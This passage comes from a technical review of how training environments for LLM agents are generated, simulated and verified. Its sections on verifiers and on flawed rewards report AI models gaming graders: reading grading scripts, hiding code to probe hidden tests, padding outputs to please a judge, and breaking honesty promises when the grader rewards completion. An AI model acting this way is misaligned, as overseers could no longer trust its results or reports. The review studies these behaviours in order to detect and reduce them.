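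Du and colleagues argue that this transfer depends on RL, but their own comparison is less clear. SFT on perfect solutions lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's average on outside benchmarks from 42.3 to 41.3, while SFT on a stronger model's successful attempts raised it to 47.9, close to the 49.6 from RL. The perfect solutions came from programs written with knowledge of the whole task, so they may have been poor examples of how to explore.

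Training on too few environments can make a model worse. Wang and colleagues found that training a 4-billion-parameter model on 10 environments severely reduced its scores, while training on 100 improved them and 526 improved them further. *Agent-World* also reports better results with more environments. But it reports that the 8-billion-parameter EnvScaler agent, trained on 191 environments, was worse than its base model at fixing software bugs, so a suite of that size can still be too narrow for some kinds of work.

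Researchers have tried to measure this variety. Wang and colleagues found no duplicate functions across their environments and almost no overlap in tool names. But tools with different names can behave alike, as they did in RandomWorld. Li and colleagues note that methods for checking correctness are fairly mature, but those for checking diversity, complexity and realism need much more research.

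### The ceiling set by the generating model

The generating model limits the quality of the environments. Wang and colleagues ran their pipeline with three models and inspected 100 environments from each:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3.5 (122B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment code that ran (%) | 86.8 | 99.0 | 77.0 |
| Feasibility of tasks (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.84 | 3.15 |
| Bugs per environment | 2.70 | 2.11 | 3.82 |

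Qwen3.5, the weakest of the three generators, produced more bugs and fewer workable tasks, but all three produced about equally varied environments. A language model, apparently Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave these scores, so Claude may have scored its own output. Coding models have since improved, and bug rates have probably fallen.

The generator doesn't have to be able to solve its own tasks as an agent. In CodeGym, the program that computes the answer can read the whole list, while the agent has to look up one item at a time. *Agent-World*'s Python solutions can also process every record in a loop. An agent trained with RL can therefore become better at such tasks than the generator. *Agent-World*'s 8-billion-parameter agent scored 8.9% on MCP-Mark, compared with 4.7% for GPT-OSS-120B, which built its environments. RL may not account for the whole difference, because the agent had first imitated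 a third model, from ByteDance.

Imitating another model sets a tighter limit on performance. For example, Awadallah and colleagues treat GPT-5.4's scores as an approximate upper bound for Fara-1.5. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites, GPT-5.4 scored 83.4% and the largest Fara-1.5 model scored 72.3%.

Solvability checks impose another limit, because they discard tasks that the checking model can't solve. Without them, though, a developer can't easily tell a hard task from a broken one. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both failed 69% of the hardest tasks in Agent World Model, those that need 11 or more calls. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence of real difficulty, but bugs must account for some of the failures. Under GRPO, a broken task that always fails only wastes computation, but one that fails at random does more harm because it can penalise good behaviour.

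Wang and colleagues try to limit this damage by having a language model make the final decision on each attempt, using both the changes in the database and the agent's actions. Training their 8-billion-parameter model with this combined check gave a BFCL score of 65.9%, compared with 60.0% with code alone and 55.5% with a language model that saw only the agent's actions.

### The cost of a usable environment

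A fair price for a generated environment has to include the ones the developer throws away. Dividing the reported cost by the share that passed gives these figures:

| System | Generator | Cost per attempt | Share kept | Cost per environment kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoEnv | Claude Sonnet 4 | $4.12 | 65% | $6.34 |
| EnvScaler | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | $1.02 | 72% | $1.43 |
| Agent World Model | GPT-5 | $0.57 | All | $0.57 |

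Agent World Model's price includes ten tasks, while each EnvScaler task adds about 6 cents. The 100 trial calls account for three quarters of EnvScaler's cost per attempt. If the estimates of blocked tasks are right, a working task costs about 6.5 cents in Agent World Model and roughly 20 cents in EnvScaler, including its share of the environment's cost.

Human review raises the share of usable environments but can easily cost more than it saves. When people reviewed AutoEnv's themes before generation, 80% of the environments passed, compared with 60% without review. This cut the cost per usable environment from about $7.20 to $4.35, a saving that would pay for only a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Fara-1.5's repeated reviews of each site must have cost far more, but they produced detailed services that people had tried to use.

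## Using a learned model as the environment

Some services are hard to reproduce in code. A search engine covers much of the public web, and a company's internal system may depend on software that outsiders can't get. A developer can instead use a learned simulator, a language model that predicts how the environment would respond. At each step, the model receives a description of the environment, the history so far and the agent's latest action, and it writes the text the agent sees next without any program carrying out the action.

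### One simulated reply

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an airline booking agent calls `get_user_details` for a customer. The simulator has the tool descriptions, the airline's policy, the conversation and one example trajectory, but no customer database. It takes what it can from the reservation details and makes up the rest, including a birth date and a home address. The agent can practise on this reply just as well as on a real one, but every later reply has to agree with the invented details.

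Deletions are harder to simulate. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent deletes `report.txt` in a terminal, and the command prints nothing. If the agent tries to read the file many turns later, a real terminal returns an error. The simulator has to infer that error from a command that had no visible effect. The file's old contents may still be in the history, and the simulator could copy them instead.

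Suppose the task is to back up a file and then delete it, but the agent deletes it first. In a real terminal, the backup fails and the attempt gets no reward. If the file reappears in the simulator, the backup works and the attempt may get the full reward. GRPO then makes every token of that attempt more likely, including those that deleted the file too early.

### How often simulators get it wrong

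*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 400 tool calls from EnvScaler's coded environments. Each model received the tool's code and the full state before the call, and had to predict the tool's reply and any changes to the state. The models almost always predicted correctly when a call would leave the state unchanged, but when a call did change it, the best model got the new state exactly right 23% of the time and the worst 10%.

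The reply often gave no sign of the error. On calls with three or more changes, four of the models still gave a word-perfect reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the state wrong. The test was strict because the models answered without written reasoning and some fields, such as timestamps from the system clock, were impossible to predict. But it also made the task easier by giving the models the current state, which a simulator normally has to work out from the history.

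Long and colleagues prompted a general language model to simulate ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and tested it on whole attempts at 100 tasks. An agent solved 97% of the tasks in the simulator, but only 3% succeeded when the researchers replayed its actions in the real game. An agent that played the real game from the start solved 93%. In one simulated attempt, the agent used a `put` command that the real game doesn't accept, but the simulator replied that the object was in place, and its later replies were all consistent with that mistake. Many ALFWorld tasks involve putting something somewhere, so this error may explain much of the drop. On SciWorld, a text game about science experiments, success fell from 92.5% in the simulator to 45% in the replays.

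### Training a model to predict environments

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) trained two models specifically to simulate environments, one with 35 billion parameters and one with 397 billion. Both cover terminals, software engineering, search, MCP tool servers, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. For phones, websites and desktops, they predict a text description of the screen, not an image.

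The models learned to predict a real environment's next observation from more than 10 million recorded trajectories. They went through further pretraining, SFT and then RL, in which a language model compared each prediction with the real observation and scored it on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. This led to reward hacking, as the model being trained began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. As one remedy, the team based a tenth of the reward on exact checks by code.

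On the team's own benchmark, the larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 54.7 for the model it started from and 58.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. No model scored above 38 in search, the hardest category.

In a separate test, the team took a 35-billion-parameter model with no simulation training and gave it RL on terminal data alone. Its predictions improved in three other categories too:

| Environment to predict | Before | After | Gain |
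|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal (used in training) | 32.8 | 47.0 | +14.2 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | +11.5 |
| Search | 20.2 | 32.0 | +11.8 |
| Tool servers | 53.5 | 58.5 | +5.0 |

These scores measure how well the model predicts environments, not its performance as an agent. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the model learned general knowledge about how actions change states and how errors spread. But the gains appeared within the first 10 training steps, and the test used the same five criteria as the reward, so some of the improvement may come from learning which kinds of predictions the judge scores highly.

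### Agents trained in simulators

A simulator with errors can still be useful for training if agents trained in it do better in real environments. DreamGym, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on recorded trajectories as its simulator. Before each reply, the system looks up similar steps from past experience, and the model reasons about what the agent's action would do. The model leaves out most of a web page's code and writes a clean list of the page's elements. It also gives a reward of 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise.

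Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of GRPO training: 80,000 steps in the real environment, training only in the simulator, and training in the simulator followed by 5,000 real steps. The table gives success rates on WebShop (online shopping), ALFWorld and WebArena (realistic websites).

| Benchmark and agent | Real only (%) | Simulator only (%) | Simulator, then real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
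| WebShop, Llama 8B | 65.0 | 63.9 | 75.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 66.1 | 68.3 | 72.1 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 8B | 70.9 | 66.3 | 75.9 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen 7B | 79.8 | 71.0 | 82.4 |
| WebArena, Llama 8B | 6.1 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| WebArena, Qwen 7B | 6.1 | 12.7 | 11.2 |

Agents trained only in the simulator did about as well on WebShop as agents trained in the real environment, and worse on ALFWorld. Adding a short period of real practice gave the best result in five of the six rows, with a sixteenth of the real steps used when training only in the real environment. The paper's text reports success above 30% on WebArena, but its results table shows only 9% to 15% for agents trained in the simulator. These agents depended indirectly on real data, because the simulator had learned from recordings of the real sites.

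Li, Inan and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini as the simulator without extra training, and also had it judge whether the agent succeeded. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on OfficeBench tasks that involve one office application and was tested on tasks that involve two or three. RL in the simulator raised its success rate from 57.8% to 64.7% with two applications and from 27.3% to 34.5% with three. RL in the real environment raised it to only 60.8% and 28.6%.

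The simulator's error messages may explain its lead. When an action failed, the real environment returned a short, fixed message, while the simulator's messages gave the specific reason, such as a meeting overlapping with a lunch break. A developer could get some of this benefit by writing more specific error messages in the real environment.

On τ²-Bench, RL in the simulator added only 2 to 3 points. Most of the gain came from SFT on 90,000 trajectories in which GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote everything, including the agent's actions and the tools' replies. SFT raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 36.9% to 58.9%. The examples that seeded these trajectories came from the same kinds of airline and retail service as the test, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would handle unfamiliar services.

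Zuo and colleagues trained 35-billion-parameter agents with their larger model as the simulator. In some runs they also gave the simulator special instructions, such as to return an occasional error or only part of a result.

| Benchmark | Before | Ordinary simulation | With special instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital tasks) | 65.4 | 69.7 | not reported |
| QwenClawBench (everyday digital tasks) | 47.9 | 55.0 | not reported |
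| Tool Decathlon (32 applications) | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCP-Mark | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 34.0 | not reported | 50.3 |

The first two rows used 4,000 simulated environments of a kind absent from the simulator's own training. With a general Qwen model as the simulator, the same training raised the Claw-Eval score by only 1.3 points and didn't raise the QwenClawBench score, so the quality of the simulator mattered. On Tool Decathlon, ordinary simulation didn't help. The special instructions made practice harder, but they also specified the final state required for success, so the improvement may come partly from more consistent replies.

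For WideSearch, the agent practised in 1,000 fictional worlds, each built around a database of invented facts, so, as in PhantomEnvironments, it couldn't answer from memory. This agent scored 50.3 on WideSearch, compared with 45.6 for an agent trained on a live search engine. But the simulator had instructions to keep full answers out of the search snippets, so the agent trained in simulation learned to open more pages, while the one trained on live search learned to open fewer. The two agents presumably also trained on different questions, since a live search engine has no pages about invented facts. The result is therefore stronger evidence that harder search practice helps than that simulation itself does.

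Learning to predict an environment can also make a model a better agent. Zuo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model only to predict single replies, with no tool calls, then tested it as an agent. Its score rose from 33.3 to 39.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 62.3 to 71.3 on BFCL. The earlier success of implicit world modelling also suggests that learning to predict helps agents. A comparison with the same amount of RL on unrelated problems would show how much of the gain comes from prediction.

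### Simulated worlds in images

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is a visual counterpart that generates a 3D world as video, frame by frame, in response to a user's movements. DeepMind has also placed SIMA 2, its agent for 3D games, in worlds that Genie 3 generated. Consistency is a problem here too, since a door might vanish when the agent looks away, much as a deleted file might reappear. A verifier also has to judge success from the images because there is no database to query.

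### Code and simulators compared

To compare the two approaches, Wang and colleagues trained agents on the same tasks and tools, once in their coded environments and once with GPT-5 simulating the replies.

| Agent | BFCL, untrained | BFCL, simulator | BFCL, code | τ²-Bench, untrained | τ²-Bench, simulator | τ²-Bench, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 54.9 | 55.5 | 64.5 | 15.8 | 13.7 | 22.6 |
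| 8B | 53.8 | 52.5 | 65.9 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 33.5 |
| 14B | 61.3 | 67.7 | 70.2 | 36.7 | 31.4 | 39.0 |

Agents trained in coded environments did better in every comparison, and training in the simulator sometimes made the agent worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the consistent state of the coded environments, but the reward may matter as much. When the judge in the coded environments saw only the agent's actions, all three agents' BFCL scores were within 4 points of the simulator results. A simulator has no database to inspect, so its judge has similarly little evidence. If the same model simulates and judges, it may also make the same mistake twice, for example by letting the agent back up a file that no longer exists and then rewarding it.

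Inconsistency causes a further problem for GRPO. A simulator that makes up missing details may give Bob a shared calendar in one attempt at a task and a private one in the next. The agent's rewards then depend partly on which version it got.

Code also takes much less compute to run than a learned model. *AutoForge* (2025) found that tool calls took almost no time to execute, and that the language model playing the user caused the main delay in getting feedback. Wang and colleagues' experiments used 1,024 attempts of up to 20 turns in each training step, so a simulator would need up to 2 million model calls over a full run of 96 steps. By comparison, generating the 526 coded environments cost about $300 at the reported price.

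A learned model becomes more useful when the real environment is slow. On WebArena, Chen and colleagues needed between a fifth and a third of the training time that RL on the real sites took. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) makes a similar case for robotics and machine-learning engineering, where a single action can take a long time. It proposes that agents practise mostly in a simulator and return to the real world occasionally to collect data and check results.

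The main advantage of learned simulators is breadth. Zhang and colleagues associate them with wider coverage and open-endedness, and coded generators with control and verifiability. Zuo and colleagues also recommend simulation for its coverage and ease of steering, not for its cost. A developer can describe a hospital's booking system in a page of text and start training, but may be unable to tell whether the simulator's replies resemble those of a real hospital's system.

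### Keeping the state in code

A hybrid environment stores the state in code and uses a language model to write the content. *OccuBench* (2026) is only partly a hybrid. It gives its simulator a structured starting state and notes on how each field should change, such as that a booking reduces the remaining inventory, but the simulator model still has to track the inventory in its context.

Long and colleagues move the record into a program. Their system, Trace2Env, first extracts rules and examples from recorded trajectories. When the agent acts, a language model uses this material to propose a reply and a list of changes to the state. The program tries the changes on a copy, checks them against the known rules, and either saves or rejects them. With Trace2Env, 85% of the ALFWorld replays succeeded, compared with 3% for the prompted simulator. The improvement on SciWorld was smaller, from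 45% to 60%. The system can still lack rules that don't appear in the recordings, and Long and colleagues have not yet trained an agent in it.

A hybrid of code and a learned model makes sense when the important facts fit in a database but the content around them is too varied to write by hand. τ²-Bench works this way, with code handling the bookings and a language model playing the customer. In a calendar environment, code could store events and permissions while a model writes colleagues' emails, and the verifier would still query the database. However, if a colleague's email says she is free on Thursday, the program has to store that too, or her next email may contradict it.

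## Checking tasks and rewards

An environment can run without errors and still be useless for training if its task can't be completed or its verifier rewards the wrong attempts. Developers rely mostly on automatic checks because there are too many generated environments to review by hand. The checks work best in a fixed order, confirming first that the environment runs and resets, then that its tasks can be solved, then that the verifier distinguishes solutions from failures, and finally that the suite as a whole is varied.

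Zhang and colleagues recommend that anyone who builds a suite of environments report on five criteria. The calendar gives an example of each.

| Criterion | What to report | In the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Executability | Share of environments that run, steps without a crash, identical replay from the same starting point | Restore the database, repeat the same calls, compare the replies |
| Signals | Share of tasks with a checkable answer, stability of rewards over repeated runs, broken rules | Run the verifier several times on the same final database |
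| Coverage | Which of the tools, dynamics, observations and feedback vary, and whether one can change alone | Add an approval rule but keep the same tools |
| Complexity | Length of the shortest solution, number of useful choices at each step, delay before feedback | Count the calls needed to give Alice access |
| Efficiency | Environments generated per hour, cost per valid environment, cost per step | Divide the total cost by the number of calendars that pass |

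Zhang and colleagues do not list solvability as a separate criterion, although a developer who reports the shortest solution must have solved the task. Their sample report for five existing suites also leaves out some of what they recommend. It lists the number of actions and the lines of code, for instance, but has no column for variety or cost.

### Does it run and reset?

A simple way to test resetting is to replay a recorded series of calls from the same starting database and compare every reply. Suppose the reset restores the events but not the permissions. Once one attempt has given Alice access, she keeps it, and every later attempt passes even if the agent does nothing. A replay test would reveal this if the developer also fixes the clock and the random seed, so that harmless differences don't hide the real ones.

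### Can the task be solved?

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, measured how often generated tasks are impossible. They had a language model write 500 websites in six fields, including shopping, banking and healthcare, with 6,842 tasks. The raw sites averaged 12.4 defects, and 48.6% of the tasks could be completed.

One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The pages looked plausible, but the mouse cost $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page. The site had no working link to the cart, and the "Add to cart" button changed the page but not the stored cart. The verifier checked whether the order was marked as placed, but no button at checkout could mark it that way.

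A program checks whether a task is solvable by trying every action the page offers from the initial state, then every action from each resulting state, up to a maximum number of steps. It stops if it reaches a state that passes the task's success test. A successful search proves that the task is solvable, but if the search fails, the task may still have a solution that takes more steps than the limit.

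Zhang, Cheng and colleagues repair broken sites instead of discarding them. Ordinary code checks links, data types and database fields, and four GPT-4 verifiers look for faults in structure, content, consistency and feasibility. When a verifier finds a fault, the system reruns only the checks that the fault could affect. For example, after finding a broken link, it rechecks the tasks that use that link. The system then makes repairs in order of dependency, such as adding a missing cart page before testing the checkout, and rechecks the affected pages. Three rounds raised the share of solvable tasks to 90.7%, and the finished sites reached 94.8%.

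Checks using ordinary code alone raised it only to 53.2%. These checks were nearly always right when they reported a defect, but they found just 39% of the defects in a hand-checked sample. A single GPT-4 verifier reached 70.4%, while a cut-down version of the full method reached 87.4% with about the same number of tokens, so the gain doesn't come only from using GPT-4 more.

A repair loop that runs until its own check passes could produce tasks that pass the check but still don't work. To test for this, the researchers wrote a second search program, which found 92.9% of tasks solvable on new sites. They also replayed 240 tasks by hand, and 91.7% worked. Although the researchers did the replaying themselves, the close agreement between the two results suggests that most of the repairs are real.

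The sites also have to stay consistent while an agent uses them. Clicks and scrolling run as ordinary code. When an action should have a lasting effect, such as placing an order, a language model proposes the database change. A program then rejects the change if it touches the wrong fields or breaks a rule. This hybrid matched a reference version 96.3% of the time, compared with 88.2% without the program's check. A language model that simulated every step matched the reference 97.1% of the time but used almost six times as many tokens.

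### Does the verifier judge correctly?

A verifier can reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one. Accepting even a small fraction of wrong solutions seriously harms training when the agent rarely succeeds.

Suppose the agent truly succeeds 2% of the time, and the verifier accepts every success but also passes 5% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 are real successes. The other 980 are failures, and 49 of them pass. The verifier rewards 69 attempts, and 49 of these, or 71%, are failures. In general, if p is the true success rate and f is the share of failures that pass,

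share of rewarded attempts that are failures = (1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + p]

| True success rate | 5% of failures pass | 1% pass | 0.1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 71% | 33% | 5% |
| 10% | 31% | 8% | 1% |
| 50% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |

A verifier that is good enough for easy tasks can therefore be far too lenient for hard ones. If a developer used the verifier in the first example to pick trajectories for SFT, most of the trajectories in the dataset would be failures.

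GRPO doesn't filter these errors out. About 33% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one false pass, and 15% would contain at least one real success. Dropping groups in which every attempt gets the same reward doesn't remove the ones with a false pass. When a false pass is the only rewarded attempt in its group, it gets an advantage of about +2.65, which is larger than the advantage each success got in the earlier example with two successes.

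These errors do more harm when they follow a pattern. Random false passes slow learning, but they push the model in no consistent direction, so real successes still stand out over many attempts. If all 49 false passes use the same trick, the trick starts out more than twice as common as the real solution and earns the same reward, so training makes it more common still. Wrong rejections can follow a pattern too. If the calendar let users share with groups, a query that checks only for Alice's name would reject an agent that gave access to a group that includes her, teaching it to avoid a valid solution.

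A developer can test a verifier on attempts whose outcome is already known. The verifier should reject an agent that does nothing, one that gives Alice read-only access, and one that gives her the required access but deletes Bob's meetings. It should accept at least two different correct routes. These tests don't need a trained model, and the developer can rerun them whenever someone changes the environment.

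The verifier must also be out of the agent's reach. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that some intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 frequently searched for the grading script and read it. It also cites tests by the evaluator METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to learn about a hidden test suite. The calendar agent can act only through the tools, but a coding agent often works on the same machine as the tests.

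Rewards for partial progress need checking as well. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues break each task's test of success into smaller conditions on the stored state, such as having the right mouse in the cart. The reward at each step is then

r = (1 if the task is complete) + 0.5 × (change in progress) − 0.2 × (1 if the program rejects an update) − 0.01

Progress runs from 0 to 1. An agent that orders the mouse in ten steps earns 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.4. An agent that meets four of five equally weighted conditions but uses all 40 steps without ordering earns 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. Because the reward depends on the change in progress, repeatedly adding and removing the same item earns nothing.

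In a comparison, this reward predicted final success better than rewards based on visible changes to the page or on a language model judge. The page-based reward gave high scores for clicking and typing that achieved nothing. The judge gave too much credit to attempts in which the page looked right but the database was wrong.

### What the checks add to training

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained a small web agent with PPO on the sites and tested it, without further training, on three outside benchmarks. WebShop simulates shopping, and MiniWoB++ consists of small browser tasks. The third benchmark was WebArena, from which they used 180 tasks that need no images, uploads or private logins.

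| Agent (% success) | WebArena subset | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on raw sites | 12.4 | 29.6 | 38.9 |
| Trained on verified sites, reward for success only | 14.7 | 37.2 | 48.5 |
| Trained on verified sites, progress rewards too | 18.6 | 43.8 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning, no training | 15.3 | 38.7 | 47.6 |

The full method beat training on raw sites by 6.2, 14.2 and 16.5 points. Progress rewards account for 3.9, 6.6 and 6.9 points of those gains, so verification accounts for at most part of them. The remaining 2.3 points on WebArena are within the margin of error. This division is also uncertain because the researchers don't specify which reward the agent trained on raw sites received.

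The comparison on outside benchmarks also doesn't separate the effect of repairing the sites from that of checking database changes during training. The researchers removed one component at a time in tests on new synthetic sites, and both mattered. The full method succeeded 58.7% of the time. Success fell to 38.5% without the feasibility verifier, 42.6% without progress rewards and 48.1% without the check on database changes.

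The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of better tasks from the effect of more tasks. Both agents trained for the same number of steps, but about half the tasks on the raw sites were impossible, so the agent on the verified sites had roughly twice as many workable tasks. One useful control would be to discard the impossible tasks without repairing anything, and another would be to double the number of raw sites.

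It's also unclear how far the result applies to LLM agents. This agent has fewer than 10 million parameters and chooses from a list of possible clicks and entries. Impossible tasks may also harm training more under PPO than under GRPO. If the input to PPO's critic doesn't show that a checkout button is broken, the critic predicts some success, and training then penalises the agent for steps that were correct. Under GRPO, such a task only wastes computation.

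### Quality, number and variety

Some researchers think the field needs better environments more than additional ones. Zhang and colleagues describe this view and accept much of it. They agree that careful human design is often the fastest way to build a good test suite. They see generating environments as useful mainly when a developer needs many controlled rule changes at a low cost per change.

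The web experiment supports improving the quality of sites, but it doesn't compare quality with the number of sites, since every condition started from the same 500. It also shows that counting defects is a poor way to measure quality. When the researchers put defects back into repaired sites, missing buttons and blocked forms did the most harm, although wrong or placeholder text was much more common. A developer with little time should therefore fix the defects that make tasks impossible or corrupt the reward, and can leave some of the faulty text as it is.

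Earlier results suggest that agents can learn useful skills from a suite with many faults. EnvScaler's agents improved on outside benchmarks even though the inspection by Wang and colleagues suggested that bugs blocked about half its tasks. Adding more tasks can partly make up for impossible ones, because the agent can still learn from the tasks that work. Adding environments doesn't make up for a consistent flaw in the verifier, because each environment that shares the flaw gives the agent more practice at exploiting it.

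Checks for variety come last because they only make sense for environments that work. A developer could take an agent that does well in one calendar environment and run it in a version with a new approval rule. If the same series of calls still works, the new version adds little variety. Counting tool names or themes wouldn't reveal this. Repairs might also reduce variety if they steer every shop towards the same path from search to checkout. The web experiment didn't measure whether this happened.

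### What a flawed reward teaches

A model can keep using a reward hack outside the task where it learned it. Search agents that had learned to paste in whole questions, for example, kept doing so on real questions. The more serious worry is that a model learns the general strategy of finding out what the grader rewards and doing that.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of misalignment arising from reward hacking in production RL, the training a developer uses for its actual models. As Højmark and colleagues summarise it, training on open reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. They attribute this to the model coming to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

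Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what a grader rewards guide its behaviour. This differs from reward hacking, because a reward-seeking model may do every task honestly as long as the grader rewards honest work. Its results would then look the same as those of a model that wants to help the user.

To tell the two apart, the researchers change what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and users or company leaders prefer the opposite. A second copy gets documents with the preferences swapped. If R is how often a copy shows the behaviour, the result is

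gap = logit R(grader prefers it) − logit R(grader prefers the opposite), where logit R = ln[R / (1 − R)]

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The two authorities must have opposite preferences. In early tests with documents about only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law preferred a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. With opposite preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please on short Python tasks.

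The researchers then applied it to versions of o3 saved during an RL run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model can finish a task only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
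| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the more striking change is that it became much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. On 14 coding tests, which used harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks, its average tendency to side with the grader also rose over the run, though the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Its choices between two other authorities changed little.

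Reward hacking seems to strengthen this tendency. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, changing the documents shifted behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points. In a version trained to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points.

Ordinary RL may not always produce reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. However, this was a course project on one model, and Olmo 3 probably had much less RL than o3.

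### Could more varied training make it worse?

The case for scaling environments is that tricks that work in only one environment earn less reward. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 attempts, divided evenly among the environments. With 10 environments, a trick that works in one of them has at most 1,000 chances to earn reward. With 1,000 environments, it has at most 10. A strategy that works everywhere can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts in either case. Such strategies include reading tool descriptions carefully, but also guessing what the grader checks.

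Van der Weij and colleagues formalise this argument in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), an Apollo Research paper written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework breaks down the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. It predicts that more varied training at fixed compute favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can outcompete other strategies even if it is very rare at the start, but the rarer it is, the more varied training must be.

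Training can make a trait more common even if the reward ignores it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulation with GRPO in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that the reward ignored became more common when it tended to occur in good actions and less common when it tended to occur in bad ones. Its frequency didn't change if no available action had it. A habit of thinking about the grader could spread the same way if attempts that include it succeed more often.

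Van der Weij and colleagues checked their framework against real RL runs, but even a framework that tracks traits accurately can leave open whether adding environments increases reward-seeking in a large model. The o3 result doesn't settle this either, because the saved versions differ in how much RL they had, not in how varied it was. A direct test would train two copies of a model with equal compute, one in a few environments and one in many, and apply the contrasting documents to both.

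### Remedies and their evidence

Fixing verifiers is the most obvious remedy, and the gpt-oss result suggests that it matters beyond the tasks whose verifiers are fixed. But it can't remove reward-seeking, because an accurate grader gives the same score to a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one.

Adding environments may not reveal that an agent has learned to pursue reward itself. In CoinRun, an agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin exposes that mistake, but no change of level exposes an agent that pursues reward, because it pursues whatever the new level rewards. Højmark and colleagues add that if the grader makes mistakes, training favours the reward-seeking model over the honest one.

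Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that a certain hack is acceptable, so that a model which uses it is still following instructions. Højmark and colleagues cite the Anthropic study among the evidence that this partly limits the spread of misalignment, and a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues as evidence that it can still generalise badly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues from incentives, without testing the claim, that inoculation prompting could help well-meaning motives earn nearly as much reward as any other, and that reward-seeking is therefore far from certain to arise.

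Training directly against bad behaviour is less reliable if the model mainly learns what graders reward in that setting. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Schoen and colleagues in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

Developers can measure reward-seeking as training proceeds. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt is unreliable because models may recognise the test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised it and wrote the code in the style that users preferred. Models are less likely to notice the test if they learn the preference through fine-tuning on invented documents. However, each copy of the model needs about 20 million tokens of these documents, and it doesn't always recall the new belief during a task.

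## Matching difficulty and task length to the agent

A task can have a known solution and a sound verifier and still teach the agent nothing, because it is too easy or too hard. Under GRPO, only groups of attempts with mixed results give a signal. If the agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a group of eight contains both outcomes is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is about 99% when p is 0.5, 34% when p is 0.05 and 8% when p is 0.01. The formula is symmetrical, so a task that the agent solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time. The right difficulty changes as training raises p. A developer can discard the groups in which every attempt got the same reward, but only after spending compute to generate them. Producing tasks of the right difficulty takes less compute.

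### POET: obstacle courses that grow with the walkers

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) is an early method for matching difficulty to the agent. It grows a collection of obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker in a 2D world. Each course has its own neural network to control the walker.

The run starts with one course of level ground. From time to time, the program copies courses that their walkers already cross well, making random changes such as a wider gap or a taller stump. It keeps a copy only if the current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it. A walker needs 230 to solve a course, so this range excludes courses where it makes almost no progress and courses it crosses easily. Each walker then trains on its own course. The program also regularly tries every walker on the other courses, and replaces a course's walker if another does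 better there.

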